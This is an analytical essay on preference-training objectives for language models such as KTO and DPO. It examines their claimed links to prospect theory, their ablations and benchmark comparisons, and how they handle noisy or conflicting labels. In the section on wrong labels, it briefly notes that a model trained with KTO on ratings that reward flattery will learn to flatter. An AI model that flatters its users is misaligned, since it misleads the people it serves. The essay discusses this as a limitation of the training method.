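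Later descriptions have often explained the weights by loss aversion again. Hugging Face describes KTO as weighting the two kinds of example "asymmetrically to reflect human loss aversion". Further down the same page, both weights default to 1, and their stated purpose is to correct for unequal numbers of examples. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* also presents the weights as controlling "asymmetric loss aversion". Afanasyev and Iov describe them more accurately, as a way to handle imbalanced data.

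### DPO's accidental loss aversion

For each pair of answers, DPO minimizes −log σ(z), where z is β times the gap between the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. In prospect-theory terms, the rejected answer supplies the reference point and log σ(z) is the value function. The pair counts as a gain when the preferred answer has the higher implied reward and as a loss when it has the lower.

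At z = 0 the curve has a value of log 0.5, or about −0.693. The ratio between the value of a loss and that of an equal gain, both measured from this point, is

$$\frac{\log\sigma(0) - \log\sigma(-z)}{\log\sigma(z) - \log\sigma(0)}$$

| Size of gain or loss, z | Value of the gain | Value of the loss | Ratio for DPO | Ratio for default KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.049 | −0.051 | 1.05 | 1 |
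| 1 | 0.380 | −0.620 | 1.63 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.566 | −1.434 | 2.53 | 1 |

For KTO, the sizes in the first column refer to βz, and the values of gains and losses in the middle columns are DPO's. DPO's ratio is above 1 at every size and grows with size, so its value function satisfies the 1979 definition of loss aversion. But the function's slope at zero is 0.5 on both sides, so it has no kink there and Köbberling and Wakker's index is exactly 1.

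DPO's loss aversion comes entirely from curvature, because its value function has no kink at zero. The curve bends downward throughout, like the utility of wealth in expected-utility theory, so losses outweigh equal gains. Prospect theory predicts that sensitivity diminishes as losses grow, but DPO's curve gets steeper. Its slope is 0.88 at a loss of 2 and 0.12 at a gain of 2, so the pairs the model ranks most wrongly have the most influence on training.

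The ratio also depends on β, an engineering setting. For a gap of 20 between the two implied rewards, the ratio is 2.53 when β is 0.1 but about 1.11 when β is 0.01. Köbberling and Wakker designed their index to be independent of the unit of payment, and here it equals 1 for either value of β.

Some researchers treat this kind of curvature as loss aversion by definition. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) adapts KTO to image-generating models and tries three value curves. It calls one of them "loss-averse", a term it applies to any concave curve (one that bends downward throughout), and notes that this curve makes its objective similar to DPO's. Tversky and Kahneman's own value function would not count as loss averse under this definition, because diminishing sensitivity makes it bend the other way for losses. A straight line, which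 treats gains and losses identically, would technically qualify.

### What makes an objective "human-aware"?

In Ethayarajh and colleagues' definition, an objective belongs to the class of human-aware losses if, apart from a constant that depends only on the data, it is an average over examples of

$$a_{x,y}\; v\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim Q}[r_\theta(x,y')]\big)$$

The term in large brackets is the answer's implied reward, possibly rescaled, minus a reference point. The reference point is the average implied reward of answers drawn from a distribution Q. The function v is the value curve, and the multiplier a determines whether training raises or lowers the value of this example. For DPO, Q always returns the rejected answer, v is log σ, and a is −1.

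They prove that PPO-Clip also belongs to the class. PPO, or Proximal Policy Optimization, is a reinforcement-learning method that was long the standard choice for training on human feedback. For each piece of text, it divides the probability under the current model by the probability under the previous version, then multiplies that ratio by a score for how much better or worse the piece turned out than expected. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2.

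The proof for PPO-Clip shows how flexible the template is. Ethayarajh and colleagues revised their proofs and some of the wording in a later version of the paper, and stated that the theoretical claims had not changed. In the revised proof, PPO-Clip's reference point is always zero, because they mix the outputs of the old and new models in exactly the proportion that makes the average implied reward zero. The value curve can differ from one piece of text to the next, and they check only that it never falls as the implied reward rises.

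For a piece of text that turned out well, PPO-Clip's value curve is e^z up to a ceiling of 1.2. Its slope rises from 1 at the reference point to 1.2 at the ceiling, so each unit of gain adds more value than the last, which is the reverse of diminishing sensitivity. Gains beyond the ceiling add nothing. For a loss and a gain of equal size, the ratio of value lost to value gained is about 0.90 at a size of 0.1 and 3.2 at a size of 1. Of the three human-aware losses compared here, PPO-Clip would therefore be loss tolerant about small amounts and strongly loss averse about larger ones, DPO would be loss averse about both, and default KTO would be neutral.

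The straight line v(z) = z also satisfies the condition, as does a curve that counts losses half as heavily as gains. We therefore cannot tell from membership in the class whether an objective is loss averse. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), which applies the idea to training machines to move safely, describes v as a function that "ensures gains are weighted differently from losses". But the definition does not require different weights, and default KTO does not use them.

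The template excludes some methods. Ordinary training on good examples raises their probability without comparing it with that of a reference model, so it involves no implied reward. Ethayarajh and colleagues also exclude unlikelihood training, an early method that lowers the probability of unwanted text. The class is therefore meaningful, but its members mainly share a comparison with another copy of the model and a rule that a higher implied reward never has a lower value. Engineers had reasons to want both before anyone linked these methods to prospect theory. If human-aware losses outperform other objectives, the comparison with a reference model is at least as plausible an explanation as their resemblance to human psychology.

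### Putting probability weighting back

KTO uses the model's probabilities unchanged, which assumes that people perceive them accurately. Liu and colleagues, who include two members of the original KTO team, set out to correct this. They illustrate probability weighting with a gamble that has a 20 percent chance of paying 100 dollars and a 60 percent chance of paying 50. A person might correctly perceive the 80 percent chance of winning something but treat the chance of winning 100 dollars as 30 percent. The 100-dollar prize then gets a weight of 0.3, and the 50-dollar prize gets the remaining 0.5 instead of 0.6.

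To imitate this distortion, they derived a rule that makes training ignore a piece of text if its probability under the trained model, divided by its probability under the reference model, falls below a random threshold. The threshold is proportional to a number between 0 and 1 drawn from a Beta distribution, which has two parameters. To match human perception, the first parameter must be γ, a constant between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a person distorts probabilities, and the second must be 1.

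Liu and colleagues then generalized the rule by adding a second threshold and allowing other parameters. They proved that PPO's clipping is a limiting case of the generalized rule, in which the thresholds stop being random. This result is weaker than the claim that clipping reproduces human perception, because ordinary clipping requires parameters outside the range that represents people. Within that range, the Beta distribution's first parameter is at most 1 and its second is 1, so it cannot shrink to a single fixed threshold above zero.

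Liu and colleagues' clipping does not introduce loss aversion either. In their tests on following instructions, the best limits for the ratio were 0.22 and 4.48. They measure outcomes on a logarithmic scale, where these limits become −1.5 and 1.5, so the clipping limits increases and decreases in probability equally.

### Whose gains and losses?

Users never see the implied reward, so someone who asks for medical advice reads the same words whether the answer's implied reward is 0 or 5. At the start of training, when the copies are identical, every implied reward is zero. A correct diagnosis and a dangerous one are therefore both at the reference point, although only the dangerous one would be a loss to the patient.

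Ethayarajh and colleagues offer a more charitable reading. They assume that people want the model to become more likely to write answers they like and less likely to write answers they dislike. Making a good answer more probable would then be a gain for the user. This is a fair account of what users want from training, but prospect theory is about outcomes that people perceive, and hardly anyone would notice an answer's probability rising from one in a million to two in a million.

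Even after ideal training, the implied reward can miss what matters to a user. Suppose every possible answer to one prompt would please the user equally, and every possible answer to another would disappoint them equally. Training that balances reward against drift would leave the model's probabilities unchanged for both prompts, so every implied reward would be zero. The difference between the prompts lies entirely in the term β log Z(x), which KTO leaves out. In a related argument against DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that two reward functions can lead to the same preferences between answers and the same ideal model, yet imply different amounts of value for the user. They conclude that fitting people's preferences need not maximize value. But because the ideal model is the same, its implied rewards are too, so KTO's value function cannot distinguish the two cases either.

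KTO's reference point, z₀, is equally remote from experience. KTO estimates it from mismatched pairs, such as a question about tax and a recipe given in reply. People may well judge an answer against others they have read, but they do not read pairs like these. The human judgment of good or bad enters earlier, when somebody labels the data. For example, if people have scored the answers, developers can mark those above the average as desirable. The average score is then a more natural counterpart to a psychological reference point than z₀ is.

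Even the labels can be a poor record of what anyone gained or lost. Most of the original KTO experiments split pairs of answers and marked the preferred one desirable and the other undesirable, so a good answer that narrowly lost to a better one counted as undesirable. Li and colleagues marked an image desirable if anyone had ever preferred it and undesirable otherwise, which produced 237,530 desirable images and 690,538 undesirable ones. A different rule would have changed some of these labels, even with the same preferences.

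The researchers acknowledge many of the gaps. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text". They leave open which value curve and reference point would describe reactions to language, and how much these vary between people and topics. Li and colleagues kept the reference point but were unsure whether prospect theory's other assumptions apply to images, so they tested several curves. Liu and colleagues see "no guarantee" that the theory extends to generative models. They assume it does because their main goal is better training, and because measuring how people perceive probabilities across so many possible outputs is impractical.

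## How well do these methods work, and which parts matter?

In the 2024 paper that introduced KTO, models trained with it generally did as well as models trained with DPO, and sometimes much better. When Ethayarajh and colleagues changed one part of KTO at a time, the shape of the value curve mattered most. The reference point seemed to help a little. Giving undesirable answers double weight, roughly as loss aversion would suggest, lowered most scores. Later comparisons by other researchers have had mixed results, and choices unrelated to prospect theory, such as which data to train on, often make a larger difference.

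### KTO against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models from the Pythia family and three from the Llama family, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). These models are weak by today's standards. The feedback came from three public datasets of preferences between answers: Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP. For KTO, the team split the pairs of answers into single answers. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' replies with good answers from the datasets, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

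KTO's advantage over DPO was partly that it depended less on supervised fine-tuning, an earlier step in which a model learns to imitate good answers. After that step, the two methods did about equally well at every size. Without it, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. DPO models that had skipped the step tended to ramble and even invent whole conversations, while KTO models kept their replies at about the usual length.

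The gap between KTO and DPO was larger when humans judged the replies than when GPT-4 did. The team trained one copy of the model Mistral 7B with DPO and another with KTO, then hired workers to compare each copy's replies with answers from the OpenAssistant dataset. After the team left out questions that needed specialist knowledge, 214 comparisons remained for each copy. The workers preferred the KTO model's reply 72.9 percent of the time and the DPO model's reply 62.1 percent of the time, a statistically significant difference. GPT-4's figures were 65.2 and 60.0 percent, which did not differ significantly. This is good evidence for KTO with one model and one dataset, although the workers never compared the two models' replies with each other. GPT-4's judgments matched the workers' on only about two thirds of the replies, so small differences in its other judgments deserve little weight.

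Splitting pairs might have given KTO an advantage, because every bad answer still had a better counterpart somewhere in the data. To check, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded growing shares of the desirable examples before training Llama 7B, and raised the weight on those that remained. The KTO model outperformed the DPO model even after they discarded 90 percent. In another test, they kept only one OpenAssistant answer per prompt, which removed 72 percent of the training data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting Mistral model's replies 63.1 percent of the time, still slightly more often than it preferred the DPO model's. These results matter most to developers who have many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but no pairs.

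### Do human-aware losses beat other objectives?

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether being a human-aware loss helps by comparing two such losses, DPO and a simplified version of PPO, with two methods outside the class. One of the outside methods, conditional supervised fine-tuning, adds a "good" or "bad" marker to each answer during training and later uses the "good" marker to request good answers. The other, Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), widens the probability gap between preferred and rejected answers while also training the model to imitate good ones.

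The two human-aware losses matched or beat the other two methods at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. Up to 7 billion parameters, none of the four methods improved much on supervised fine-tuning alone. The simplified PPO trained on a fixed set of answers and scored every preferred answer +1 and every rejected answer −1, yet it matched DPO on every model except the largest. The team took this as a sign that good-or-bad labels might be enough, which led them to KTO.

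Comparing two methods with two others cannot isolate the effect of resembling human psychology. Both human-aware losses compare the model with a reference copy, while the other two methods rely partly on imitation. The team also adapted the methods to different degrees. They gave PPO a wider clipping range, a penalty for drift and a larger network for predicting scores, because these changes made training more stable. They simplified SLiC because the original procedure was slow. They acknowledge that it is hard to say whether being a human-aware loss helps, because the methods in both groups vary so much.

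A larger comparison gives little support to the idea that a method works well because it belongs to the class. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight objectives, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates (the size of each training step) in each main setup. Some objectives score an answer by its implied reward. Two others, ORPO and ASFT, use the answer's odds under the trained model alone, so they have no reference model and fall outside the class. The choice of score made no consistent difference. On ArenaHard, a test of difficult user requests, Llama 3.1 8B had a win rate of 20.9 percent after training with ORPO and 19.0 percent after DPO, a difference well within the margin of error.

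The better methods were the ones that worked on pairs of answers. DPO and ORPO train on the gap between two answers, while ASFT, like KTO, pushes the probability of each answer up or down separately. With Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each of the four pairwise methods beat each of the four others on both main tests of instruction following. ASFT came last on ArenaHard among the Llama 3.1 8B models, at 13.5 percent, even though it uses the same kind of score as ORPO.

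Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that the training setup can determine whether a method performs well. ORPO normally combines imitation and preference training in one stage. When they moved the imitation into a separate first stage, ORPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, another test of instruction following, rose from 14.8 to 24.1 percent, about level with DPO. ORPO was one of the methods that KTO had beaten in 2024, and a fairer setup might have helped some of the others too.

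### Taking KTO apart

To test KTO's design, Ethayarajh and colleagues changed one part of it at a time. They started from Zephyr, a version of Mistral 7B already trained with supervised fine-tuning, and trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated judgments. The table shows the results on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and AlpacaEval 2, and the average over these and three other tests.

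| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 36.1 |
| Default KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 | 38.1 |
| KTO without the reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 | 38.8 |
| KTO with a concave curve | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 | 36.4 |
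| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 29.7 |

Default KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K but did worse on TydiQA, a set of questions in several languages, where it scored 31.2 and DPO scored 36.5.

Replacing KTO's default curve with DPO's concave one, log σ, removed nearly all of KTO's advantage over DPO. Unlike the default, the concave curve is loss averse under the 1979 definition, and it scored worse. But the switch also removed diminishing sensitivity to losses, and the experiment can't show which of the two changes lowered the scores.

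The straight line removes diminishing sensitivity, and the score on BIG-Bench Hard fell sharply to 6.1. That one score pulls down the overall average. On the other five tests, the straight-line version averaged 34.4, below default KTO's 37.3 but almost the same as DPO's 34.5, and it beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

A low score on BIG-Bench Hard is poor evidence that a model has become worse in general. Scoring requires an exact match, so a model that reasons well can fail by presenting its answers in the wrong format. Elsewhere in the paper, a small Qwen model trained with KTO scored 32.4 on this test when supervised fine-tuning came first. Without that step and with a higher β, it scored only 20.4, but its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 13.0 to 16.6.

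Fixing the reference point at zero lowered scores on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard by about 4 points each and hardly affected AlpacaEval 2. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that developers can sometimes skip estimating the reference point to save computation. If a model has already learned to imitate the same desirable answers, the estimate soon approaches zero anyway.

Removing the reference model saves memory because the computer no longer has to hold a second copy of the model. The version without it averaged only 1.1 points lower, although the team also raised the weight on desirable examples to 1.75. With a weight of 1.5 or 2.0, this version scored several points lower still on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. The comparison with a reference model, which defines the class of human-aware losses, therefore mattered less here than the shape of the curve.

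The undesirable examples also seem to matter. In a separate experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained with KTO on desirable examples alone. The average score was 31.1 with β at 0.1 and 29.6 with β at 0.01, compared with 29.7 for supervised fine-tuning on the same answers.

The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test of about 200 questions. With that many questions, the margin of error for the difference between two models that each get about half right is roughly 10 percentage points, although it could be smaller because the models answered the same questions. The 4-point drop from removing the reference point is well inside this margin, and the 11-point drop with the concave curve is just outside it. The models' answers were also generated with some randomness, and the paper doesn't report how much the scores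 would vary if the team repeated the training.

Some versions may also not have run at their best settings. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally used DPO's learning rate for all methods to keep the comparison even. They later found that KTO usually works best with a rate 2 to 10 times as high, and that performance depends on the learning rate more than on any other setting. The shared rate may therefore have understated what default KTO can do, but a different rate might also have improved some of the altered versions. Changing β, which controls how soon the curve flattens, also made a considerable difference, with GSM8K scores ranging from 54.0 with β at 0.01 to 45.0 with β at 0.5.

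### Does it help to weight bad answers more heavily?

The label weights can be compared more directly with the human λ. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the weight on undesirable examples at 1 and varied the weight on desirable ones. A ratio of 2 in the table means that undesirable examples counted twice as much as desirable ones, which is close to the average λ of 1.955 in Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis. MMLU tests general knowledge, and HumanEval tests programming.

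| Weight on undesirable ÷ weight on desirable | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 57.4 | 32.2 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 58.3 | 30.3 |
| 1 (default) | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 58.5 | 32.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 58.1 | 32.1 |

Equal weights gave the best scores on three of the four tests. On HumanEval, they did slightly worse than both the most loss-averse and the most gain-sensitive settings. Counting undesirable examples twice as heavily lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by 22.1 points, while counting desirable examples twice as heavily lowered it by 7.3. On GSM8K, the drops were 6.5 and 10.5 points respectively. These results give no reason to copy a human λ of about 2, but they don't establish that models should be gain-sensitive either.

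A developer who used Walasek and colleagues' lower estimate of 1.31 would see little drop in performance. At a ratio of 1.33, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard scores were no more than 2 points below those at the default ratio. The test is too imprecise to distinguish mild loss aversion from none.

Ethayarajh and colleagues first recommended giving desirable examples between 1 and 4/3 times the influence of undesirable ones, and later raised the upper limit to 3/2. Their own results better support equal influence, at least on UltraFeedback. That dataset supplied equal numbers of both kinds of example, and giving desirable ones 4/3 times the weight of undesirable ones lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard by 7.2 points.

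They suggest that desirable examples may matter more because most benchmarks reward good answers and do not especially punish bad ones. A mathematics test, for instance, gives a slightly wrong answer and a dangerous one the same score. They also suggest that weighting undesirable examples more heavily may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output, but they did not test this.

None of these experiments tests loss aversion exactly as prospect theory defines it. Ethayarajh and colleagues left a closer match to future work. It would give a desirable answer more weight while the answer's implied reward was below the reference point.

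Other researchers have often kept the default of equal label weights. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) used them for its KTO baseline after a search for good settings. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), which examines what models learn from preference pairs, also set both weights to 1. It used the same learning rate for KTO and DPO, despite the original advice to use a higher rate for KTO.

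### Where KTO leads and where it trails

Researchers still use KTO. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it to train models that write code, and *ToolRec* (2026) applies it to the queries that an assistant recommends to users. Continued use is weak evidence that KTO outperforms competing methods, since researchers may choose it simply because it can learn from unpaired feedback.

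Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test KTO, but they tested a very close relative. For a preferred answer with implied reward r_w and a rejected answer with implied reward r_l, the objective APO-Zero is

$$-\sigma(\beta r_w) + \sigma(\beta r_l)$$

APO-Zero is KTO with equal label weights and the reference point fixed at zero, apart from a constant that has no effect on training. It is therefore nearly the same as the version without a reference point that beat DPO in Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments. That advantage did not appear in a comparison with more careful tuning. On ArenaHard, Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.3 percent after training with APO-Zero and 19.0 percent after training with DPO. The margins of error overlap, so APO-Zero appears to have been no better than DPO. On an easier task, summarizing Reddit posts, APO-Zero had the highest score of all eight methods at 92.6 percent, but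 DPO scored nearly as high, at 91.2 percent.

Two recent studies tested KTO itself. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, examined how well training on one kind of material carries over to another. For example, they trained models to summarize Reddit posts and tested them on news articles, and trained models to handle cybercrime requests safely and tested them on requests about violence. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MR-ALIGN*, tried to make reasoning models more accurate on factual questions and compared KTO with supervised fine-tuning.

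| Test | Model | KTO | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to requests about violence | OLMo-3-7B | 76.5 | DPO: 58.1 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1 | DPO: 89.9 |
| Summaries of news articles | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.1 | DPO: 58.1 |
| Science questions | Qwen3-8B | 69.3 | Supervised fine-tuning: 68.2 |
| Science questions | Qwen3-4B | 66.5 | Supervised fine-tuning: 65.8 |
| Science questions | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28.5 | Supervised fine-tuning: 36.1 |

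KTO's clearest lead, on safety, depended heavily on the training setup. The models in the first row had no supervised fine-tuning. When KTO followed supervised fine-tuning on the cybercrime data, its score on requests about violence fell from 76.5 to 61.6 for OLMo and from 70.5 to 35.5 for Llama. On cybercrime requests, the best DPO version of OLMo scored 82.7, ahead of KTO's best of 74.5. These figures leave out versions that learned from a stronger model. The score measures only how often an automatic filter does not flag a reply, so a useless reply can count as safe.

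The choice of objective made little difference when models were trained on an engineering forum and tested on questions from a cooking forum. Elsewhere, better data made more difference than the choice between KTO and DPO. When a stronger model supplied example summaries of news articles, Llama's summarization score rose to 83.0 with KTO and 78.5 with DPO. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 83.4. But the summaries also became repetitive. About 10 percent of the DPO model's summaries followed a stock pattern that began with "The article discusses".

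Wang and colleagues' results are mixed too. With Qwen3-8B, KTO slightly outscored supervised fine-tuning on four of five datasets but scored lower on long answers (80.7 versus 85.0). With Qwen3-4B, KTO scored below the original model on four of the five. Wang and colleagues' own method keeps KTO's curve and reference point but changes how much each step of the model's reasoning contributes to the implied reward. It beat plain KTO on the science questions with all three models, and the DeepSeek model's score rose from 28.5 to 39.6.

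*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also introduces a method that beat KTO, on the Anthropic-HH dataset. New methods often win in the papers that propose them, and their inventors have every reason to tune them well. The same caution applies to the 2024 results in KTO's favor.

The comparisons do not support a general ranking of KTO and DPO. KTO is a sensible choice when feedback comes as single marks, or when one kind of mark is much rarer than the other. When pairs are available, developers have good reason to test both.

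### Fresh answers and a moving reference model

DPO and KTO usually train on a fixed collection of answers, often generated by other models. In online training, the model generates new answers as it learns, and a reward model scores them. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches by training Llama3-8B-Instruct with DPO, KTO and GRPO, a simpler relative of PPO, using the same prompts and the same reward model. For all three objectives, online training produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on fixed answers did.

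Liu and colleagues then made fixed answers work about as well as fresh ones by making two changes inspired by prospect theory. The first was to update the reference model regularly during training, so that it lagged only slightly behind the model being trained. They compare this to people's standards shifting as a model improves. The second was to clip the probability ratios, which they link to probability weighting.

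Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model. Without those updates, performance was as poor as with ordinary training on fixed answers, though closing the gap completely also required clipping. Updating the reference model is not specific to prospect theory, since online methods already do it routinely. The update interval also mattered, in ways that the psychology did not predict. On instruction following, updating every step or every fourth step worked equally well. In mathematics, updating every step made training collapse, but intervals of 12 to 24 steps worked.

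The quality of the answers still mattered. Results were significantly worse when Liu and colleagues trained only on the quarter of answers to which the original model assigned the lowest probability.

Liu and colleagues also compared ordinary clipping, which uses fixed limits, with the random thresholds they had derived from human probability weighting. They adopted the fixed limits, which performed just as well and made training more stable. In these experiments, following the psychological theory more closely brought no measurable benefit.

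## Can their success be explained without psychology?

Their success can largely be explained without psychology. KTO's formula limits the damage from wrong and contradictory labels, whether or not it matches how people think. Other researchers have arrived at similar methods through the mathematics of classification and probability distributions. *Humanline* makes the best case for a psychological explanation, tracing the success of several training methods to the way people distort probabilities. Its experiments produced large improvements, but they support the psychological part of its argument least.

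### How KTO limits the damage from wrong labels

Training changes a model in small steps. The gradient of an example determines the direction and size of the step it contributes. For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues give it as

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = d\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

As before, z is the answer's distance from the reference point and λ_y is its label weight. The sign d is −1 for desirable answers and +1 for undesirable ones, and it determines whether training raises or lowers the answer's probability.

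The factor σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)) controls how much the example counts. For an answer marked desirable, the table compares this factor with the corresponding one for DPO's concave curve.

| βz | Pull with KTO's curve | Pull with the concave curve |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 1.00 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Suppose someone gives a dangerous answer a thumbs up by mistake. Correctly labeled examples teach the model to avoid similar answers, so the implied reward of this one falls far below the reference point. When βz reaches −5, the mislabeled example has about 1/38 of the influence it had at the start. With the concave curve, its influence would have doubled, and it would affect training more than any correctly labeled example.

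The flat ends of KTO's curve also keep examples that are difficult but correctly labeled from having much effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may therefore fail to learn complicated preferences, and they suggest using a lower β and training for longer.

Random labeling errors also tend to cancel out. With equal label weights of 1, the amounts that an answer contributes to the objective under the two labels, 1 − σ(βz) and σ(βz), always add up to 1, a property that machine-learning researchers call symmetry. If 20 percent of labels are wrong at random, a good answer adds on average

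$$0.8\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big) + 0.2\,\sigma(\beta z) = 0.2 + 0.6\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)$$

This is the original curve, compressed and shifted upward. The same happens to the curve for bad answers, so the errors weaken the push from each example but leave the best possible model unchanged. The concave curve is not symmetric, so with the same errors it would stop pushing the good answer upward once βz reached about 1.39.

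Errors cancel only if they are unrelated to what the answers say, are equally common among good and bad answers, and affect fewer than half of the labels. If raters consistently reward flattery, for example, KTO will learn to flatter.

It is unclear how much of KTO's performance this explains. KTO's scores fell when Ethayarajh and colleagues substituted the concave curve, but they did not test whether adding wrong labels would widen the gap. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01, which moves the flat ends ten times farther away, did not reduce KTO's score on school mathematics. That counts somewhat against the explanation, although a lower β also lets the model drift farther from the reference model.

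### When people disagree

Labels can also conflict because people want different things. If a share q of raters mark an answer desirable and the rest mark it undesirable, its average contribution to KTO's objective is

$$q\,\lambda_D + \big[(1-q)\,\lambda_U - q\,\lambda_D\big]\,\sigma(\beta z)$$

Training makes the answer more likely when the term in square brackets is negative. With equal label weights, this happens when more than half of the raters like the answer. If undesirable answers had 2.25 times the weight of desirable ones, to match Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of λ, it would happen only when more than 69 percent of raters liked the answer.

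Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related theorem about two answers, A and B, where most people prefer A. If the majority is small enough and the reference model favors B strongly enough, the model that best meets DPO's objective still gives B the higher probability. KTO with equal label weights always makes A more probable relative to B.

For example, suppose 60 percent of people prefer A, β is 0.1, and the reference model gives A a probability of 1 percent and B 99 percent. DPO's ideal model multiplies the odds of A by

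$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

which raises A to about 37 percent. B therefore remains the more likely answer, although most people prefer A. KTO has no such stopping point. If nothing else interferes, it keeps raising A toward 100 percent, although progress slows as the curve flattens.

The theorem is less damaging to DPO than it may seem. In this example, DPO also moves toward the majority's choice, raising its probability from 1 percent to 37 percent, and the theorem compares DPO's end result with only the direction of KTO's steps. The example also depends on a narrow majority. If 70 percent of people preferred A, DPO would raise A's probability to about 98 percent. But a reference model can easily favor one long answer over another by a factor of far more than 99, because small differences in the probability of each word multiply.

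The guarantee for KTO depends on equal label weights, so it can fail if the weights imitate human loss aversion. If the weight on undesirable answers is 2.25 in the same example, the term in square brackets is 0.4 × 2.25 − 0.6 = 0.3 for A and 0.6 × 2.25 − 0.4 = 0.95 for B, so training pushes both answers down.

The push against B is stronger, but the push against A has more effect at the first step. The two probabilities must add up to 1, and moving a little probability from one answer to the other changes the logarithm of A's probability 99 times as much as the logarithm of B's. The majority's preferred answer therefore becomes even rarer. In this case, adding loss aversion would remove one of the advantages that Ethayarajh and colleagues claim for KTO.

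Following the majority is not always desirable either. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that it conflicts with many theories of fairness, such as the philosopher John Rawls's, which gives priority to the worst off. KTO pushes the model in the same direction whether the majority is 51 percent or 99 percent, while the ideal model under DPO depends on the size of the majority.

### Ratings as a classification problem

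A spam filter learns from individual messages marked "spam" or "not spam", without anyone comparing one message with another. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to explain how a language model can learn from single ratings. The paper's classifier predicts whether an answer received a thumbs up, using the answer's implied reward as its score.

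They relate the standard training objective for such a classifier, called binary cross-entropy, to DPO's. Let r_w be β times the implied reward of a preferred answer and r_l the same quantity for a rejected answer. Then

$$-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) \;<\; -\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$$

The left side is DPO's objective, and the right side is the classifier's. Without the logarithms, the left side is 1 + e^(−r_w + r_l), while the right side is the product (1 + e^(−r_w))(1 + e^(r_l)), which contains the same two terms plus two positive ones. The classifier's objective is therefore an upper bound on DPO's, so lowering it far enough also lowers DPO's. The right side handles each answer separately, so training doesn't need pairs.

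The ceiling can be well above DPO's objective. Suppose training has raised both answers' scores, to r_w = 3 and r_l = 1. DPO's objective depends only on the gap of 2 and equals 0.13, but the classifier's objective, which is the ceiling, equals 1.36 because the bad answer still has a positive score. Subtracting 2 from both scores lowers the ceiling to 0.63. Jung and colleagues prove that the best amount to subtract is the midpoint between the two scores. In practice, they use the midpoint between the average scores of the good and bad answers.

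This midpoint serves the same purpose as KTO's reference point, but its justification is purely mathematical. Ethayarajh and colleagues also justify KTO's reference point in a way that doesn't depend on how people judge answers. If training made a good answer more probable by a crude change, such as starting every reply with "Certainly", it would also make many other answers more probable. The reference point would rise too, so the model would make no progress unless it learned a change specific to good answers.

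Jung and colleagues add a second correction, for differences between prompts. If a model writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up ratings will come from writing prompts and most thumbs-down ratings from coding prompts. The classifier could then learn to recognize coding rather than bad answers. To prevent this, they train a small model to estimate how likely a prompt is to have come from the thumbs-down set, and they weight the thumbs-down examples accordingly. A bad answer to a prompt with an 80 percent chance of coming from that set gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Like KTO's label weights, this correction is meant to fix an imbalance in the data.

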